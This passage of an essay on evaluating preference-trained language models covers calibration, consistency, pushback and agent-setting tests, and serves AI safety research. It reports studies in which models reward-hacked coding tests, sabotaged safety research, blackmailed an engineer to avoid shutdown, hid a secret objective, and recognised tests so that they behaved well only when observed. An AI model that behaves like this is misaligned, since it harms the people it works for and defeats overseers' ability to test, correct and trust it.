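*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found a similar loss of calibration in an RLHF-trained model and a simple repair. Dividing the log probabilities of the possible answers by 2.5, then rescaling, restored most of the calibration. This suggests that training had raised the original probabilities to roughly the power 2.5. A model that had favoured one of two answers by 70% to 30% would then favour it by 89% to 11%. So the trained model's probabilities still showed which answers were doubtful, but they overstated its confidence. The repair works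 where software can read the probabilities, but it doesn't help a user who sees "a normal dose is fine with food" without the probability behind it.

The evidence suggests that confident wording in trained models comes from the preference labels and the reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the annotators who labelled preference data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

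A reward model with that bias rewards guessing. Suppose it gives a score of 2 to a confident correct answer, 1.5 to a confident wrong one because annotators seldom caught the error, and 0.5 to "I'm not sure, ask a pharmacist." A confident guess then scores higher than the honest answer even if it is certain to be wrong. If annotators had caught the errors and the wrong answer scored −1, guessing would score higher on average only when the policy was more than 50% likely to be right. Labels from people who check facts therefore improve abstention as well as accuracy.

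These studies are at least two years old, and no comparable public measurements exist for the leading models of late 2026. The SimpleQA figures show that a developer can produce a model that abstains far more often and loses little accuracy. Developers can easily measure whether a round of preference training moved a model towards or away from this behaviour by running the same questions on the checkpoints from before and after training and comparing the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

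Evaluators need to check the answer key before trusting any of these numbers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered every question correctly would have scored about 84%. When time is short, the best questions to check are those the two checkpoints answered differently, because they determine which one scores higher.

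### Rewordings, repeats and pushback

To test consistency, the developer writes several versions of each question that should have the same answer. For the warfarin question, these could be the original, a version with the brand names Advil and Coumadin, a misspelled one, one about the user's mother, and one inside a long message about a sore knee. The model answers each version several times at the sampling settings that users will get. Graders compare the substance of the answers and ignore the wording. They should report how often the answers to all versions of a question are all correct, mixed or all wrong.

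High accuracy on single questions can hide a lot of inconsistency. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of five versions, and its errors are independent, it is right on all five with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So nearly a quarter of the groups would contain at least one wrong answer.

Real errors aren't independent, because all five versions depend on the same fact. A model that has learned nothing about how ibuprofen affects people on warfarin will probably fail every version, and one that has learned it thoroughly will pass them all. Three models with the same average accuracy can therefore have quite different results on groups:

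| Pattern of errors | Single answers right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer fails independently | 95% | 77% |
| 90% of questions are always right, the rest right half the time | 95% | 90% |
| A question fails in every version or in none | 95% | 95% |

The last model lacks some facts, which better training data might supply. The first model has the knowledge but applies it unreliably, so asking it the same question several times and taking the majority answer would help.

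The best current figures come from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

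The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Their scores on this stricter measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure that credits success in any of several tries, so they were able to do the tasks they sometimes failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

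Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these scores describe performance on known weak spots, not on ordinary easy questions. The test also compares finished models, so it can't show whether preference training made any of them more or less consistent. A developer can find out by running question families on checkpoints from before and after preference training.

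How a model responds to pushback needs its own test, and the one Blank and colleagues ran on Olmo 3 is well designed. Every model in the study answered the questions correctly at first, so a wrong second answer had to come from the challenge rather than ignorance. The researchers also averaged over 11 challenges of varying force, because mild and blunt ones can give very different results. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers made the model give in at least as often as DPO did, so switching to one of them wouldn't have avoided the problem.

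A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score under this design, but it would be useless to a pharmacist who corrects it. To fix this, a second set of questions tests whether the model switches from a wrong answer when the user supplies the right one with a reason. Preference training has improved the model's response to pushback only if the model gives up correct answers less often and still gives up wrong ones.

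### Whether trained behaviour carries over to new settings

All of these tests resemble a chat, and so did most preference data for years. Models now also work as agents, which use tools to run code, send messages and complete long tasks with little supervision. A model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well as an agent.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then ran reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and around the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

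The researchers then applied standard RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model did well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training helped. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating, the experiment shows that such misbehaviour can arise but not how often it does.

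*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure in released Claude 4 models to a similar gap. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant training data, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the RLHF data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. In situations this data didn't cover, the models seemed to fall back on their pretraining and continue the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI. The misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

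They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, mostly by fine-tuning on example responses, and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime):

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also discuss the ethics of the choice | about 3% |
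| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| A small set of chats advising users on *their* ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the one in the row above, and resembled the test much less. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits. Near-copies can therefore do harm indirectly, because a model can pass the test while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

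The researchers tried using Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF, to select the best responses to the near-copies. This worked even less well than a simple filter for good behaviour. They think the preference model was a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. If so, a reward model can become inaccurate outside chat just when the policy needs correcting there.

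Misbehaviour on the agent scenarios also fell substantially when the researchers added descriptions of tools to the chat-based safety prompts used in ordinary training. They did not change the requests or give the model any reason to use the tools.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The Kutasov results fit that description, since most of what Kutasov's team tried first worked only near the training data.

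In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general ability. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents would have no benchmark to optimise for if nobody had described the failure yet.

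A developer should set aside at least one test in a setting unlike the training data, and never train on anything like it. If the policy will have tools, the test should provide them.

### When the model recognises a test

Test results can misrepresent how a model behaves in use if the model can tell test prompts from real ones. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is 9.5%.

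OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores then mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. His worry is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, and an ordinary test can't measure the size of any change.

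Developers often check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, such as a remark that the scenario seems artificial. This catches only what the model writes down. Lindsey expects reading outputs and reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without words. He mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

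The simplest way to make a test harder for the model to recognise is to use realistic prompts. A developer can take real conversations, with permission and with personal details removed, and have both checkpoints continue them. Another method is *activation steering*, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test and suppress it while the model answers. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's use of steering on Claude Sonnet as a case where a simple method beat more complex ones. If the model misbehaves more with the pattern suppressed, the original score was too good. This result needs careful interpretation, because steering can also disturb other behaviour.

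Outside investigators can also look for problems that no existing test covers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model trained to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The fourth team failed; it could only query the model and had no access to its internals or training data. The sample is small, but it suggests that outsiders who can only query a model may miss what preference training has taught it.

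### Missing data or a limit of the method

These failures have two possible explanations, and they call for different work.

One explanation is that the training data left gaps. The models learned chat behaviour from chat data and misbehaved on agent tasks, which the data did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues reached this conclusion about Claude 4, and the improvement from adding unused tools supports it. Work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner also supports it, because training can often reduce a failure well beyond the examples used once somebody has described and measured it. If gaps are the whole problem, developers should collect more varied prompts and keep testing.

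The other explanation is that judging outputs doesn't constrain a model's dispositions enough. A label records which of two answers looked better but not why the model gave that answer, and several dispositions can produce the same answer. A model might warn about warfarin because it has learned to protect patients or because it has learned that graders like warnings, and these dispositions would lead to different behavior only where nobody is grading.

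The most direct evidence that fine-tuning examples alone don't determine a model's values comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing different statements of intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on which statement their documents had discussed. More fine-tuning examples of the same kind might not have removed the difference.

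Removing bad outputs from the training data doesn't reliably remove a trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Gemini picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. Blank and colleagues found much the same with preference pairs, where filtering out suspicious examples failed but changing the models that wrote the answers worked.

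The two explanations partly overlap. Missing data explains the gap between chat and agent tasks well. But if it were the only cause, training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the test should have nearly eliminated the failure, and it only reduced the failure rate from 22% to 15%. The responses that worked better also gave reasons, which rule out some of the dispositions that would fit the action alone. Since those reasons are also part of the training outputs, the limit applies to data that shows only the right action, and perhaps not to all training on outputs.

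Better measurements may narrow the disagreement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for identifying which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A developer can also test directly by adding training data from one new setting and measuring behaviour in another that resembles neither the old data nor the new.

Developers can't safely put a model in a real situation where misbehaviour could succeed. They can imitate one, but the more easily the model recognises the imitation, the less its good behaviour there shows about what it would do in a real one. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) asks how models that follow instructions when misbehaviour couldn't succeed could be made to behave well when it could. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic writing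 as evhub (2025), thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.
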